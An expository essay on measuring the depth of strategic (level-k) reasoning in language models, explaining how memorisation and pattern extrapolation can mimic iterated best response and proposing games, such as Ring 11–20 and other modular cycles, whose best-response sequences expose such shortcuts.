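# Distinguishing multi-step strategic reasoning from pattern extrapolation in language-model evaluations

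## Iterated best response, and how a model can match it without iterating

Level-k reasoning is a theory from behavioural economics about how far people think ahead when their payoff depends on what others do. The simplest player ignores the others, the next plans against a player who ignores the others, the one after that plans against that planner, and so on. Researchers now use the theory to test large language models. They give a model a game in which each further step of thinking leads to a different move, and they infer the depth of its reasoning from the move it submits. This inference is sound only if the model reached the move by taking those steps. In many of these games, the right moves form a pattern that a model can continue without considering the other player.

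*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) includes a game that illustrates how this happens. Two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 without seeing the other's choice, and each receives their own number as a payoff. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets a bonus of 24, and a player whose number is exactly 1 below gets a bonus of 8.

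A player who ignores the opponent picks the highest number allowed, 70. A player who expects 70 has three options worth comparing: 68 yields 68 + 24 = 92, 69 yields 69 + 8 = 77, and 70 yields 70. So that player picks 68. A player who expects 68 makes the same comparison and picks 66, and one who expects 66 picks 64.

| Level | Expects | 2 below pays | 1 below pays | 70 pays | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
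| 1 | 70 | 92 | 77 | 70 | 68 |
| 2 | 68 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 66 |
| 3 | 66 | 88 | 73 | 70 | 64 |

The winning option's lead over 70 shrinks by 2 at each level, which is easy to overlook because the winning option is the same kind of move every time.

Some vocabulary. A player's *best response* is the action that pays it most, given what it believes the others will do. The *anchor* is the action assigned to the level-0 player, here 70, and the whole calculation starts from it. A *level-k player* best-responds to the belief that the others are level k-1. Write a(k) for the action of the level-k player and BR for best response, and the theory comes down to one line:

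a(k) = BR(a(k-1)), starting from the anchor a(0).

The actions this produces at each level form the *response sequence*: 70 at level 0, then 68, 66, 64 and so on down to 50 at level 10. The *target depth* of a test question is the level at which the model must play to be correct, which is one above its opponent's level. For example, if an evaluator tells a model that it faces a level-5 player, who will choose 60, the target depth is 6 and the correct submission is 58.

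### What people do

The theory dates from the mid-1990s. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to a fraction p of the group's average. When p is two thirds, someone who starts from 50 reaches about 33 in one step, 22 in two and 15 in three. Full game-theoretic reasoning ends at 0. When p was one half or two thirds, nobody chose 0 in the first round, and almost half the choices were near one or two steps. Across all her sessions, only 6 to 10 percent of choices were at three steps or more. According to Nagel, Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, had already found depths of one and two, along with some play of the Nash equilibrium (a combination of choices where no player gains by changing only their own). Their follow-up, *On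 Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), sorted people into types by what each type believes about the other players.

The 50-to-70 game is based on one that Arad and Rubinstein designed in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012) to remove anything that might keep people from thinking further. Players request between 11 and 20 shekels, receive that amount, and gain 20 more if they request exactly one less than the other player. Of 108 economics students, 12 percent chose 19 (level 1), 30 percent chose 18 (level 2) and 32 percent chose 17 (level 3). Hardly anyone deliberately went deeper, even in a variant where going lower cost nothing extra.

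Arad and Rubinstein interpreted such numbers cautiously, because every request in their game is the level-k action for some k. A student who asks for 13 counts as level 7 however the student chose it. When the students wrote down their reasons afterwards, those who had chosen between 11 and 16 often said they had guessed. One student explained 16 as fourth-level reasoning, and nobody explained a lower number as the result of five or more steps.

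Level-k theory is ambiguous about whether a player's level describes their choice or the process behind it. Arad and Rubinstein's level-k player behaves *as if* best-responding to level k-1, so how the player reached the number doesn't matter. Georganas, Healy and Weber instead describe sophistication as the number of best-response iterations a player performs in choosing an action. Economists interested in the process have tended to look for evidence beyond the choice. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) recorded both the payoffs subjects looked up and the choices they made. The two definitions differ fairly little for people, since so few get past three steps and most who do seem to be guessing. They can differ widely for a language model, which can easily submit the level-9 number without working through nine steps.

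### Right answers without k steps

The model may simply remember the answer. The original money-request game has a published solution and a literature around it. Zhang and Sarkar reasonably assume that results from standard games of this kind are in the training text, so they moved the range and changed the bonuses. A model that remembers only "ask for one less" will answer 69 to an opponent at 70, and collect 77 when 92 was available. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes a looser kind of recall, in which the model retrieves a *depth* associated with the category of game instead of working one out from the specific game. If so, a model's choice in a guessing game is much stronger evidence of which family of games it recognised than of what it did with the payoffs.

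The model may instead extrapolate, continuing a regularity from the first values without checking that the best response still follows it. It computes 68, which is 2 below the anchor of 70, then multiplies that drop by nine and subtracts the result from 70. This gives 52, the correct level-9 action, after only one best-response calculation and some simple arithmetic. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge this problem in three of their four games, where the numbers change by a constant amount over nearly the whole tested range. They write that in those games, neither accuracy nor their measures of depth can distinguish a model that iterates from one that extrapolates.

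A third shortcut is available when the opponent's past play is visible. If an opponent has chosen 60 in game after game, replying with 58 takes a single comparison, but 58 is also a(6), so a scorer who looks only at the number will record six levels. Nagel's later rounds show the same effect in people. She announced the average after each round, and in one session with p at one half, the median choices in successive rounds were 17, 7, 3 and 2. A choice of 3 is about four steps from the starting point of 50, but only about two from the average of 10.9 that players had just seen. Nagel found that the most common depth, counted from the last average, stayed at two throughout, so the choices fell because the starting point fell.

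Random guessing is a smaller problem than any of these. Eleven of the 21 permitted numbers in the 50-to-70 game lie on the response sequence, so a model choosing at random would pick a number that matches some depth of reasoning more than half the time. It would match the target depth about one time in 21.

### Knowing that the step continues

I don't think a model has to work out nine best responses one after another for its level-9 answer to count as real strategic reasoning. The 50-to-70 game shows why not.

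Suppose a player expects the opponent to choose some number a, with a at least 52. Choosing a - 2 pays a + 22, choosing a - 1 pays a + 7, and the best remaining option, 70, pays 70. Since a + 22 is always more than a + 7, and is more than 70 whenever a is above 48, undercutting by 2 is the best response to every number from 52 up. Against 50 or 51, a - 2 is out of range, and the best response is 70.

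A model that has derived this can go straight to level 9. The sequence starts at 70 and falls by 2 at each step, and no number that anyone has to respond to on the way down is below 52, so the answer is 52. Skipping the intermediate levels is valid because the model has proved something that covers all of them. A model that computes 68 and 66 and then extends the difference of 2 to level 9 also gets 52 by the same arithmetic, but it hasn't proved that the same step applies at every level.

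The two models' answers differ only where the step no longer applies. When asked for the best response to a level-10 player, who chooses 50, the first model answers 70 because it encodes where its rule stops applying. The second continues the step and answers 48, which is not a permitted choice.

That failure is at the edge of the range, where a model might detect the error. A small change to the payoffs moves it to the middle. Suppose the larger bonus were 15 and everything else stayed the same. Levels 0 to 7 would choose the same numbers as before, 70 down to 56. But against 56, undercutting by 2 now pays 54 + 15 = 69, while taking 70 pays 70. Undercutting's lead, which shrinks at each step in the table, has run out, so the level-8 action is 70. The extrapolating model answers 54, after seven steps that gave no sign the pattern would break.

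It can be hard to tell where a written argument falls between these two. In a sample transcript that Zhang and Sarkar constructed as an illustration, the player checks the first step in full and then generalises that undercutting by 2 always gains 24 for a sacrifice of 2, so each level subtracts 2. This resembles the valid argument, but it compares undercutting with *matching* the opponent, when the serious alternative is taking 70, and the loss from giving up 70 grows with every level. The conclusion is true with a bonus of 24, but with a bonus of 15 the same reasoning (a gain of 15 for a sacrifice of 2) would read just as well and the conclusion would be false from level 8 on. The sample player compares its final choice with 70 before submitting, and at level 8 that check would catch the mistake.

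People can reason several levels deep without holding nested beliefs about what the other player believes, as Arad and Rubinstein point out. A level-3 player can reason that level 0 plays A, so level 1 plays B, so level 2 plays C, so the answer is D, remembering only the latest result at each stage. A model that uses the valid shortcut to find the level-9 answer can therefore still be reasoning strategically, even without nine nested beliefs. The general rule skips the iteration as well as the nested beliefs, but the payoffs still justify every move, as they do in step-by-step iteration. With extrapolation, the payoffs justify only the first step or two.

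Extrapolation is often reasonable, because the rules treat most numbers alike and a few equal steps are some evidence that the next will be equal too. But a model that only extrapolates cannot detect when the pattern fails, and no score from the 50-to-70 game at depths 1 to 10 will reveal this weakness. Zhang and Sarkar's fourth game, Ring 11–20, includes a step that breaks off early to test for it.

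### What a depth score is for

The difference matters only if we want to know more than how a model plays this one game, and people usually do, because they hope to use depth scores to predict play in other games. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) reports that level-k models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. A first response is made before there is any record of play, so the level has to be estimated from other games. Saying that a model "plays at level 8" is useful if it lets us predict what the model will do when the bonus is 15, but for the extrapolator that prediction is wrong.

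Some older evidence suggests that models handle new payoffs better after seeing a procedure than after seeing only right answers. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) gave Codex, a since-superseded OpenAI model, two example games and then tested it on new payoffs. Codex found the best response in 13 of 35 simple two-player games when the examples showed only the chosen action, and in all 35 when they spelled out the search through the options and their values. The opponent was always naive, so this is evidence about a single best response, not chains of them. The models were also weak enough that I would apply only the contrast to newer models, not the numbers.

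Simulating people raises the same issue. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, built artificial players by instructing GPT-4o to reason to various depths, and picked the mixture that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's students. They then drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the level-k players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to what people did as GPT-4o without such instructions. Manning and Horton had also tried instructions with no theory in them, such as telling the model to pick particular numbers. Some of these fitted one version of the money-request game well but failed on the others. Because researchers wrote the instructions, these results don't show how a model reasons without them, but they do show that a good fit in one game is weak evidence of a good fit in others if it depends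 on that game's numbers.

Zhang and Sarkar say measuring depth matters for safety because a player that reasons further can exploit one that reasons less far. In the money-request games the harm is slight, because undercutting someone doesn't reduce what they receive. In an all-pay auction, where both sides pay their bids and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12, a player who correctly foresees a bid of 4 can bid 5 and gain 7, while the other player loses 4. A model that scored 9 by continuing a constant step looks well protected against an opponent that thinks eight steps ahead. But in a game where the step breaks, an opponent who knows the model's habit can subtract the first two numbers to find the step and use it to predict the model's move.

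## Choosing a game in which every depth has its own action

Lowering the larger bonus from 24 to 15 in the 50-to-70 game exposes a model that keeps subtracting 2, because the level-8 action becomes 70 instead of 54. But the level-0 player also chooses 70, so an evaluator can't tell whether a model that submits 70 worked through eight best responses or ignored the opponent. To infer depth from actions, an evaluator first has to compute the response sequence and check that no action appears twice within the range of depths the test will cover.

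Zhang and Sarkar call this property level-K distinguishability. A game has it up to depth K if

a(i) ≠ a(j) for every pair of levels 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K.

The range includes the anchor because a model that doesn't reason about the opponent at all is likely to submit the level-0 action.

Every game with a finite list of actions loses distinguishability at some depth. If the sequence reaches only R different actions, the game can distinguish depths 0 to R-1 at most. Levels 0 to R make R+1 levels, so at least two of them must share an action.

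Zhang and Sarkar show that each of their four games reaches this limit exactly. Any game does if each step has a single best response. Each action then depends only on the one before it, so once an action repeats, no new ones can follow. An evaluator can therefore find the limit by listing the actions until one repeats. With a bonus of 15, the list returns to 70 after eight actions, so the game separates depths 0 to 7.

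R can be much smaller than the number of actions the rules allow. In the original 50-to-70 game, 20 of the 21 permitted numbers are a best response to some number the opponent could choose. The exception is 69, which would be the best response only to 71, a number outside the range. But repeated best responses starting from 70 reach only eleven numbers, so levels beyond depth 10 don't have their own actions.

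The number of depths a game can separate also depends on the level-0 action. If the level-0 player chose 69, the sequence would run down the odd numbers to 51, jump to 70 and run down the even ones, reaching all 21 numbers and separating depths 0 to 20. But nothing in the rules makes 69 a natural choice for a naive player. Zhang and Sarkar choose the level-0 action by assuming that every bonus is granted whatever the opponent does, then taking the action with the highest payoff. In the 50-to-70 game, that payoff is the player's own number plus 32, which is highest at 70.

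The game also needs a check for ties, which give a level more than one correct action. With a bonus of 16, the level-8 player could answer 56 with either 54 or 70, the anchor, since both pay 70. Zhang and Sarkar break ties by taking the smallest number, but they also confirm that no tie occurs along their sequences.

### Games that repeat too soon

Dividing a pool of items seems like a good test of whether a model thinks about the other side. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) has language-model agents negotiate over peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each agent privately valuing the three differently. Zhang and Sarkar reduce this to a single round, in which each side claims a bundle and receives it only if the two claims fit within the pool. If every item is worth something to a player, that player's best response is to claim everything the other side leaves.

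If the pool is q and the level-0 claim is s, level 1 claims q - s, and level 2 claims q - (q - s), which is s again. For example, with a pool of 5 peppers, 4 cherries and 3 strawberries and a level-0 claim of 3, 1 and 2, level 1 claims 2, 3 and 1, level 2 returns to 3, 1 and 2, and the two claims alternate from there. The rules allow 120 different claims, but the sequence uses only two. Changing the items' values doesn't help, because the best response is the same for any positive values.

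This weakens *K-Level Reasoning* less than Zhang and Sarkar imply. *K-Level Reasoning* scored the negotiation by which agent ended up with more value and took its depth figures from a guessing game. Its negotiation also runs over several offers, which may reveal more than a single claim would. Because of the collapse, depth can't be inferred from one proposal.

In rock-paper-scissors, the first three levels each have their own action, and then the actions repeat. If level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again, as does level 6.

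| Game | Response sequence | Different actions | Depths it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item division, one round | s, q - s, then s | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | rock, paper, scissors, then rock | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| 50-to-70 game, bonus of 15 | 70, 68, … 56, then 70 | 8 | 0 to 7 |
| Original 11–20 money request | 20, 19, … 11, then 20 | 10 | 0 to 9 |
| 50-to-70 game, bonus of 24 | 70, 68, … 50, then 70 | 11 | 0 to 10 |
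| All-pay auction, bids 0 to 10, prize 12 | 0, 1, … 10, then 0 | 11 | 0 to 10 |

### Twenty-four choices on a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, a single action can fit several depths of reasoning. Rock in reply to scissors might reflect no levels of reasoning, or three, or six. One remedy is to use a cyclic game with more actions, as Frey and Goldstone (2012) did with human players in *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*. In their Mod Game, everyone in a group picks a number from 1 to 24 and earns a point for each other player whose number they exceed by exactly one, with 1 counting as one above 24. Frey and Goldstone chose 24 numbers to reduce the ambiguity that comes with only three actions. Each depth from 0 to 23 has its own action, and that range extends far beyond the depth anyone expects of a person.

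Groups of 2 to 10 students played 200 rounds, with six seconds for each choice. Eight of the original 167 participants repeated one number for 25 rounds or more. Since one such player affects a whole group, Frey and Goldstone discarded every session that included one, leaving 123 people. The main results hold with everyone included. Players moved round the circle together instead of settling on a number or choosing at random. They typically landed 4 to 8 places beyond their own previous choice, with an average of 4.7.

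Frey and Goldstone convert 4.7 places into 2.35 steps of reasoning by counting two places as one step. The result matches the one to three steps usual in other experiments. If each level were instead a best response, starting from the player's last number, each place would count as one level and the same behaviour would be nearly five levels deep. Both counts assume that a player who doesn't reason at all repeats their last choice, an assumption Frey and Goldstone admit is hard to defend. The larger circle gives each depth its own action, but an evaluator still has to specify where the counting starts and how many places make up one step.

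The players may not have iterated. They had six seconds per choice, and Frey and Goldstone think it unlikely that they worked through the whole process every round. They suggest that players could have used the picture of the circle instead. In *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics* (2015), Frey and Goldstone ran the Mod Game with 83 new players, along with a variant on an unbounded number line. Some groups made jumps that would imply up to ten levels of reasoning, yet people answered within ten seconds however far they jumped. A habit of adding a fixed number to one's last choice would produce this. Frey and Goldstone still prefer iterated reasoning as the explanation, partly because most jumps were small and players often mentioned such reasoning afterwards. But they accept that people may use it only to understand what the others are doing, and choose their own numbers by habit.

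### Separating depths by position

Kneeland's ring games, from *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015), separate depths of reasoning without relying on a row of numbers. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and a neighbour's. In a game with four players, Ann, Bea, Carl and Dana, only Dana has an action that pays best whatever anyone else does, so she needs only to be rational to find it. Carl's payoff depends on Dana's action, so to find his best action he must also believe that she is rational. Bea's depends on Carl's, so she must believe that he is rational and that he believes Dana is. Ann needs one more layer of belief. Someone who plays each position in turn shows how many of these layers they use.

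This identifies an *order of rationality*. Unlike a level, it requires no anchor, that is, no assumption about what a naive player would do. Each seat can also have its own payoff table, so there is no regular step for a player to continue. The drawback is that the ring needs another seat for every further order. According to Zhang and Sarkar, Kneeland's games and those that followed were aimed at the depths people reach, at most about four, and included no condition for separating greater depths. Their own Ring 11–20 uses the ring arrangement but keeps the level-k anchor.

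### Different actions that follow a rule

Nagel's guessing game avoids repeats altogether if players can choose fractions. Yet when the target is two thirds of the average, each level's number is two thirds of the one before (50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8), so the whole sequence fits in one formula, where p is the fraction:

a(k) = 50 × p^k, and therefore k = log(a(k)/50) / log p.

In the two-thirds-of-the-average game, the depth of reasoning determines how far an answer is from 50. A model that knows the starting point and the fraction can therefore calculate the level-9 choice, 1.3, by multiplying 50 by two thirds to the ninth power. The 50-to-70 game has the same weakness, except that the model would subtract instead of multiply. Giving every depth its own action lets an evaluator tell which depth an answer *matches*, but the model could still have used a formula to get there without reasoning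 through each step.

The guessing game has two further defects. If players must choose whole numbers, the rounded choices for levels 0 to 10 are 50, 33, 22, 15, 10, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so levels 9 and 10 coincide. And when only the closest guess wins, the best response is rarely a single number. If ten other players all choose 50, for example, any whole number from 13 to 49 wins outright, including the numbers assigned to levels 1, 2 and 3. Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, acknowledge that the best response may not be unique and instead use a "best guess", the fraction times the expected average. That is sensible for scoring, but a player who chooses 22 when everyone else chooses 50 hasn't made a mistake.

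### Depths reported for language models

Most published depths for language models come from games with one or more of these problems. In *K-Level Reasoning*, GPT-4 played a version of the guessing game with a fraction of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues report a depth of 0.25 when they asked it directly for a number and 1.89 when they used their own method, close to the 1.91 they give for readers of financial newspapers. Each depth is the number of times you multiply 50 by the fraction to get the average choice. With their method, GPT-4's average was 32.79, which is 50 × 0.8^1.89. The readers' average was 23.08, but they played with a fraction of two thirds, so their depth was nearly the same.

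The method also does the iterating for the model. A program asks GPT-4 what each other player would choose without considering anyone else, then puts those predictions in a new prompt and asks GPT-4 to respond to them. It repeats this once for each further level. Zhang and colleagues count the non-strategic player as K=1, so their K=3 corresponds to level 2 here, for which the exact answer is 32. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could take single steps when a program arranged them in order, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would chain the steps unaided.

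In December 2024, Lee and Kader tested six models, collecting 100 responses from each model per condition. They estimated the average number of reasoning steps by fitting a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which a player expects opponents from a mixture of all lower levels, not just the one directly below. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the set, the estimate was 4.38 in the two-thirds guessing game, 2.84 in a two-person guessing game and about 1 in the 11–20 money-request game, where people averaged more than 3. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* would attribute this spread to the model recalling a depth for each kind of game. The fitted depths can't confirm this, because a model would choose the same number whether it recalled the depth or computed it.

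Reversing the direction of the guesses is more revealing. When Lee and Kader set the fraction to 4/3, so that each level guesses higher than the one below, o1's estimated depth fell to 0.80. They suggest that the training text mostly contains versions in which the guesses go down. The changed game separates fewer depths, since the guesses run 50, 66.7, 88.9 and then stay at the maximum of 100, but 0.80 is well below the depth at which they reach that maximum. However, Lee and Kader also cite an earlier experiment with a fraction of 1.3 in which people's estimated depth was zero, so the drop may be due more to the difficulty of this version than to reliance on recall.

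The two-person guessing game, which comes from Costa-Gomes and Crawford, protects better against extrapolation. Each player has their own permitted range and their own target. In one example, player 1 chooses from 100 to 900 and aims at half of player 2's number, while player 2 chooses from 100 to 500 and aims at one and a half times player 1's. Player 1's actions for levels 0 to 5 are 500, 150, 250, 112.5, 187.5 and 100. The numbers go down and up, so a model that continued the change from 500 to 150 would be wrong at level 2. In this game, o1's reasoning depth was 2.84 steps, still above the human figure of just under 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.75.

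This is probably the best evidence in the older studies that a model did more than continue a pattern. But a substantial share of o1's choices matched the Nash equilibrium, which a player can find without working through the levels. When the product of the two targets is below 1, as it is here (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), the lower limits determine the equilibrium.

Lee and Kader also found a false positive. Claude Instant's answers in the 11–20 game were split about evenly between 15 and 16, and 16 is the level-4 action. They reclassified the answers as random after noticing that the midpoint of the range is 15.5. Checking that levels have different actions won't detect this kind of false positive, because the competing explanation isn't another level. An evaluator should also check where the midpoint and other eye-catching numbers fall. In the 50-to-70 game, for example, the midpoint is 60, which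 is the correct answer at a target depth of 5.

Small payoff matrices pose a more basic difficulty because they have too few actions to give each depth its own. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports fitted depths for 22 models across 13 games, the highest being 4.74 for o1 in a competitive game. Its printed examples have two or three actions per player. One is a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 upwards defects. In the baseline version of the dilemma, the highest estimated depth is 3.895, for Granite-3.1-MoE, the smallest model listed, while the estimate for o1 is 0.143.

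Such numbers can arise because the statistical model assumes that deeper players also choose more consistently. A language model that defects in all 30 trials therefore gets a high depth estimate, though it may never have considered the other player. In one of the games with hidden information, five models have exactly the same estimate, 4.225, probably because they all made the same choice almost every time. We could learn little from that about how they reached the choice. Jia and colleagues separately examined the written reasoning of three leading models, which is a more promising source of evidence about how models choose than the fitted depths.

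A related doubt applies to CHBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. As Zhang and Sarkar describe it, CHBench fits level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models to language models' choices and caps the deepest type at 4, where the fit stops improving. The language models might reason no deeper than level 4, but it is equally possible that levels 5 and above share actions with lower levels in those games, in which case adding them couldn't improve the fit. Zhang and Sarkar complain that no one checked for shared actions over the range tested, either in CHBench or in the other studies they review.

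Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, came closer to a design that excludes shortcuts. They told models how deeply the opponent reasoned and found that most could best-respond at fairly deep levels. When left to choose their own depth in the guessing game, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often stopped at level 3. Those results have the usual problem of a constant ratio. But they also included a new game that is just a table of payoffs, with no story and no meaningful numbers for actions. One player picks a row from A to F and the other picks a column from K to P.

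If level 0 picks at random, the row player's best responses for levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A. Each of these six levels has its own action, and the letters follow no pattern that a model could extend. A model has to work out each action from the payoffs, except at level 6, where the payoffs contain a shortcut. Both players receive the same amount in every cell, so each best response leads to a better cell, and the level-6 row contains the largest payoff in the table, 96. A model that picks the row with the largest number therefore gets level 6 right. At level 7 the row player returns to F, the level-5 action.

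Zhang and Sarkar extended the tested range to depth 10 in August 2026, using newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. A payoff table covering target depths 1 to 10 would need at least ten rows, with payoffs chosen so that the best responses passed through every row without ending on an obvious maximum. Ring 11–20 instead uses two bonuses to produce an irregular sequence of best responses.

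## Building a sequence that extrapolation gets wrong

In Ring 11–20, five players sit in a ring and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 without seeing the others' choices. Everyone receives their own number as a payoff. A player whose number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's gets a bonus of 10, and a player whose number is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's gets a bonus of 3.

Zhang and Sarkar assume that a level-k player expects both neighbours to be level k-1, and so expects the same number, c, from each. Only three replies are worth comparing:

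- c - 3 pays c - 3 + 10 = c + 7.
- c + 7 pays c + 7 + 3 = c + 10, but it is out of range if c is above 13.
- 20 pays 20, even with no bonus.

If c is 14 or more, going up by 7 is impossible and going down by 3 gives a payoff of at least 21, so the player goes down. If c is 11, 12 or 13, going up by 7 gives at least 21 and always 3 more than going down, so the player goes up. For example, if the neighbours choose 11, choosing 8 gives 18, choosing 20 gives 20 and choosing 18 gives 21.

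The anchor is 20 because a player who ignores the neighbours chooses the highest number. The table compares the resulting sequence with the one a model would produce by subtracting 3 every time.

| Level | Expects | Best response | Payoff | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 20 | | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
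| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | out of range |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 | out of range |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 | out of range |

This is a *modular sequence*, meaning one that moves a fixed number of places around a cycle. The cycle here is the numbers 11 to 20, with 11 following 20. Each best response moves three places back, so the best response to 11 is 18. A step that passes the end of the range like this is a *wrap*, and wraps come at levels 4, 7 and 10. Because 3 and 10 have no common factor greater than 1, the sequence visits all ten numbers before it returns to 20 at level 10, so each depth from 0 to 9 gives a different number.

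A model that extrapolates misses the wrap at level 4, which can be worked out only from the payoffs. From then on, its answers are below 11. No level chooses a number that low, so its wrong answers can't be mistaken for correct answers at another depth. Only level 4 chooses 18, so the correct answer also identifies the level, whereas in the 50-to-70 game with a bonus of 15, the break led back to the anchor.

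### Extrapolating the neighbours instead

Zhang and Sarkar's comparison assumes that the model extrapolates its own move. The model could instead extrapolate the neighbours' move and then calculate one best response. At target depth 4, the neighbours are level 3 and choose 11, which the model can extrapolate correctly. It then compares 8, 18 and 20 and correctly answers 18.

Extrapolation goes wrong at target depth 5, where the neighbours choose 18 but the model predicts 8. If they had chosen 8, the payoffs would be 15 for submitting 5, 18 for submitting 15, and 20 for submitting 20, so the model submits 20. It also submits 20 at target depths 6 and 7, where it predicts 5 and 2. A submission of 20 matches both level 0 and level 10, so Zhang and Sarkar don't assign it a depth. A model that ignored its neighbours would also submit 20, and the only way to tell the two models apart is to check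 what each predicted the neighbours would choose.

So a wrap exposes this kind of model only if it comes at least one level before the target depth. A correct answer at target depth 4 is weak evidence of iteration, and the useful depths are 5 to 9. At target depth 10, a model that loses track and falls back on the highest number answers correctly by accident, which is a good reason to leave that depth out, as Zhang and Sarkar do.

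A more careful extrapolator might work out the first four levels correctly and conclude that the pattern is three drops of 3 followed by a rise of 7. Continuing from 18, it would predict 15, 12 and 9 for levels 5 to 7, but the level-7 action is 19. It would then add 7 to its 9 to get 16 for level 8 and subtract 3 to get 13 for level 9, both of which are correct. Level 7 is the only depth up to 9 where its prediction is wrong, so an evaluator who tests a sample of depths to save money could easily miss the error.

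These predictions give two baseline scores. Across target depths 1 to 9, a model that extrapolates its own move would get three right (33 percent), and one that extrapolates its neighbours' move would get four right (44 percent). Three of the four models Zhang and Sarkar tested scored well above both baselines when told how deeply the neighbours reasoned.

### The linear games and one exception

The other three games in the set have *linear sequences*, which change by the same amount at every level. In the 50-to-70 game and the all-pay auction, this holds at every target depth from 1 to 10.

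The Nash demand game has one break, at level 10. Two players each demand a whole number from 1 to 20 out of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, each player receives their demand. If they add up to more, the player with the smaller demand receives 80 percent of that demand and the other receives nothing. If the demands are equal and add up to more than 20, neither player receives anything.

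A player who expects the opponent to demand a has two sensible replies. Conceding means demanding what is left, 20 - a, and receiving all of it. Undercutting means demanding a - 1 and receiving 0.8 × (a - 1). Undercutting pays more when

0.8 × (a - 1) > 20 - a, which means a > 20.8 / 1.8, or about 11.56.

The level-0 player demands 20, and the demand falls by 1 at each level until the level-9 player demands 11. Undercutting is still the better response to 12, since it yields 8.8 and conceding yields 8. But against 11, undercutting with a demand of 10 yields 8, while conceding with a demand of 9 yields 9. The level-10 player therefore demands 9, whereas extrapolation gives 10. After that, the sequence alternates between 11 and 9, because conceding to 9 means demanding 11 and conceding to 11 means demanding 9.

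This break comes too late in the sequence to be much use. A model that extrapolates its own demand gets only one depth in ten wrong and scores 90 percent. A model that extrapolates the opponent's demand gets all ten right, because it correctly predicts 11 for level 9 and a single comparison then gives 9. An evaluator could catch this second model by asking about target depth 11. The model would predict a demand of 10 and match it with 10, but the opponent actually demands 9 and the right reply is 11. That question could be marked right or wrong but couldn't measure depth, because the level-9 player also demands 11.

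### Conditions for other cycles

Zhang and Sarkar present only one modular game, and a test that uses the same game repeatedly will end up in training text. Other modular games are easy to make. I derived the general conditions below and the games built from them myself, so anyone using them should first list every best response and check for ties.

Suppose the choices run up to N, and the cycle consists of the top m of them, from N - m + 1 to N. A player gets a bonus B1 for being exactly d below the left neighbour and a bonus B2 for being exactly m - d above the right neighbour. In Ring 11–20, m is 10 and d is 3. If d and m have no common factor, the best responses visit all m numbers whenever three conditions hold:

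- B1 > m - 1. Going down by d can lead as low as N - m + 1, and that number plus B1 has to beat taking N.
- B2 > d - 1. A wrap can lead as low as N - d + 1, and that number plus B2 has to beat taking N.
- B1 < m + B2. At a wrap, going down pays c - d + B1 and going up pays c + m - d + B2, and going up has to pay more.

Ring 11–20 satisfies these conditions with 10 > 9, 3 > 2 and 10 < 13. Its bonuses are the smallest whole numbers that satisfy them. If the larger bonus were 9, for instance, a player who expects 14 would be indifferent between 11 and 20.

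The requirement about common factors matters because a cycle of ten with a step of 4 would visit only five numbers before repeating.

For a new game, take m = 13, d = 5, B1 = 14 and B2 = 6, again with choices from 1 to 20. The cycle runs from 8 to 20, and the smaller bonus goes to a player who is exactly 8 above the right neighbour. The conditions hold, since 14 > 12, 6 > 4 and 14 < 19. A player who expects 13 or more goes down by 5, and one who expects 8 to 12 goes up by 8. Against 10, for example, 5 pays 19, 20 pays 20 and 18 pays 24. Starting from 20, the sequence is

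20, 15, 10, 18, 13, 8, 16, 11, 19, 14, 9, 17, 12,

and then 20 again, so the game separates depths 0 to 12.

The longer cycle is also harder for a model that looks for a repeating pattern. The pattern of down 5, down 5, up 8 holds for two full rounds, from level 0 to level 6. The sequence then goes down only once before it goes up, so the level-8 action is 19 instead of the 6 that the pattern predicts.

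In this game, plain extrapolation gives 20, 15, 10, 5 and then 0. Because 0 isn't a legal choice, a model could detect at level 4 that something is wrong. Raising N, the largest legal choice, fixes this without affecting the three conditions, since N doesn't appear in any of them. With choices from 1 to 40 and the same bonuses, the sequence starts 40, 35, 30, 38, and the extrapolated answers stay legal through level 7.

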